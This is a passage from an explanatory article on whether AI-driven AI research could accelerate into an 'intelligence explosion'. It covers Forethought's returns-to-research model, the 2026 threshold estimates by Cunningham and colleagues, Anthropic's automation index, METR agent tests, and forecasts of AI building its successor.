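|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 | 119% | never |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | 94% | 16 months |
| Image recognition | 1.4 | 82% | 5.6 months |
| Reinforcement learning, use of data | 1.6 | 77% | 4.4 months |
| Logic problem solvers | 3.5 | 61% | 2.6 months |

Forethought considers image recognition the most relevant of these. The estimate for image recognition has a 90% range of 0.8 to 2.4, so the data are consistent with both a fizzle and an explosion. The estimates also measure research by the number of researchers in a field, although those researchers had more computing power every year.

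That matters because the argument holds computing power fixed. Suppose researchers and chips contribute equally, so that research depends on the square root of each. Doubling the artificial researchers without adding chips then raises research by only 41%. B becomes 1/2 − 1/ρ, which is positive only if ρ is above 2, and the ρ for image recognition is lower than that. Forethought replies that better software also makes experiments need less computing power, so the same chips could run more of them. If that effect is strong enough, it restores the original condition.

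A fizzle could still be dramatic, and the lack of a singularity in the formula might matter little to people living through it. With ρ = 0.7 and a first doubling that takes one month, Forethought calculates that software would improve about thirtyfold in a little under a year before slowing down.

### The evidence from 2026

The AI systems of 2026 do only part of the research, so the present question is whether the partial loop is already strong enough to sustain itself. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, say that it is if AI progress would speed up even with no growth in outside inputs such as people and chips. They multiply three numbers and ask whether the product is above 1:

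- The return to research, which is growth in algorithmic efficiency divided by growth in research effort. They assume that both triple each year, so the ratio is 1.
- The gain in capability from better algorithms, which they put at 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) for each unit of growth in the logarithm of efficiency.
- The extra research effort that one more ECI point produces. They have almost no direct data on this.

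Since 1 × 6.5 × 0.15 is about 1, the loop sustains itself if each ECI point raises research effort by at least 15%. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the actual figure from a survey in which Anthropic's staff said Claude made them four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released when AI's benefit to engineers was still unclear. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, below the 15% threshold, which would have required about a tenfold gain.

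This result could easily change under different estimates. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that algorithmic efficiency rises tenfold a year rather than threefold, which would lower the threshold to about 7%. But technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. People are also just one input to research, and one estimate puts salaries at about a third of the cost of developing a model. The table applies these alternatives to the same 16 points.

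| Productivity gain | Extra research effort per ECI point | Above 15%? | Above 7%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourfold, for all of research | 9% | No | Yes |
| Twofold, for all of research | 4% | No | No |
| Fourfold, for a third of research | 3% | No | No |

The gain per point could also have risen recently, which the average would not show. If the entire fourfold gain came with the last eight points, it would average 19% a point over those eight, above either threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is growing. One sign is that OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and Parker Whitfill wrote in a note for METR (2026) that the calibration is "very loose" and that they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

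AI companies have more direct evidence, though they are measuring themselves. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* found that the company's engineers merged about eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, according to Cunningham and colleagues. In September Anthropic published an index of automation, based on ratings by its own models, in which Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Yet Anthropic reported no sustained doubling of its pace of progress in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, also released in September.

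These findings are compatible. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the remaining 74% no faster than before, the work as a whole would go only 35% faster. To double the pace, AI would have to do half of the work. The index rose from 1% to 26% in six months, so it could reach 50% soon, but its growth so far covers the easiest tasks, and the last ones to be automated may be the hardest.

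*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares AI agents to robots that pick only the low-hanging fruit. METR tested agents on a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, in which people had made training 33 times faster in 82 steps. The Decoder reports that METR put the human cost of each further 1% gain in speed at about $2,500. Six AI models, each with up to $10,000 to spend, started from an already well-optimised record and made only small contributions. Improving on that record is hard, but it is the relevant test for a loop in which AI improves AI, because each generation begins where the last one stopped.

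Even a loop that passes the threshold may soon fall below it again. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a training process with two parts, only one of which AI can improve. If each part uses half the computation, cutting one part's share to zero only doubles overall efficiency, and further gains then depend on improving the other. Some new algorithms may also help only on larger computers, so a fixed stock of chips would limit the gains from better ideas. And AI might improve quickly at tasks that a computer can check, including much of AI research, but more slowly in the abilities that matter to the wider economy.

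Forecasts of how soon any of this will happen vary widely. In a 2025 METR study, experts gave a median 20% chance, and experienced forecasters 8%, that growth in effective computation would triple by 2029. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI system able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. His forecast is about a different event, because a system could build its successor without any human help and still take longer over each generation than over the last, as Forethought's model predicts if ρ is below 1.
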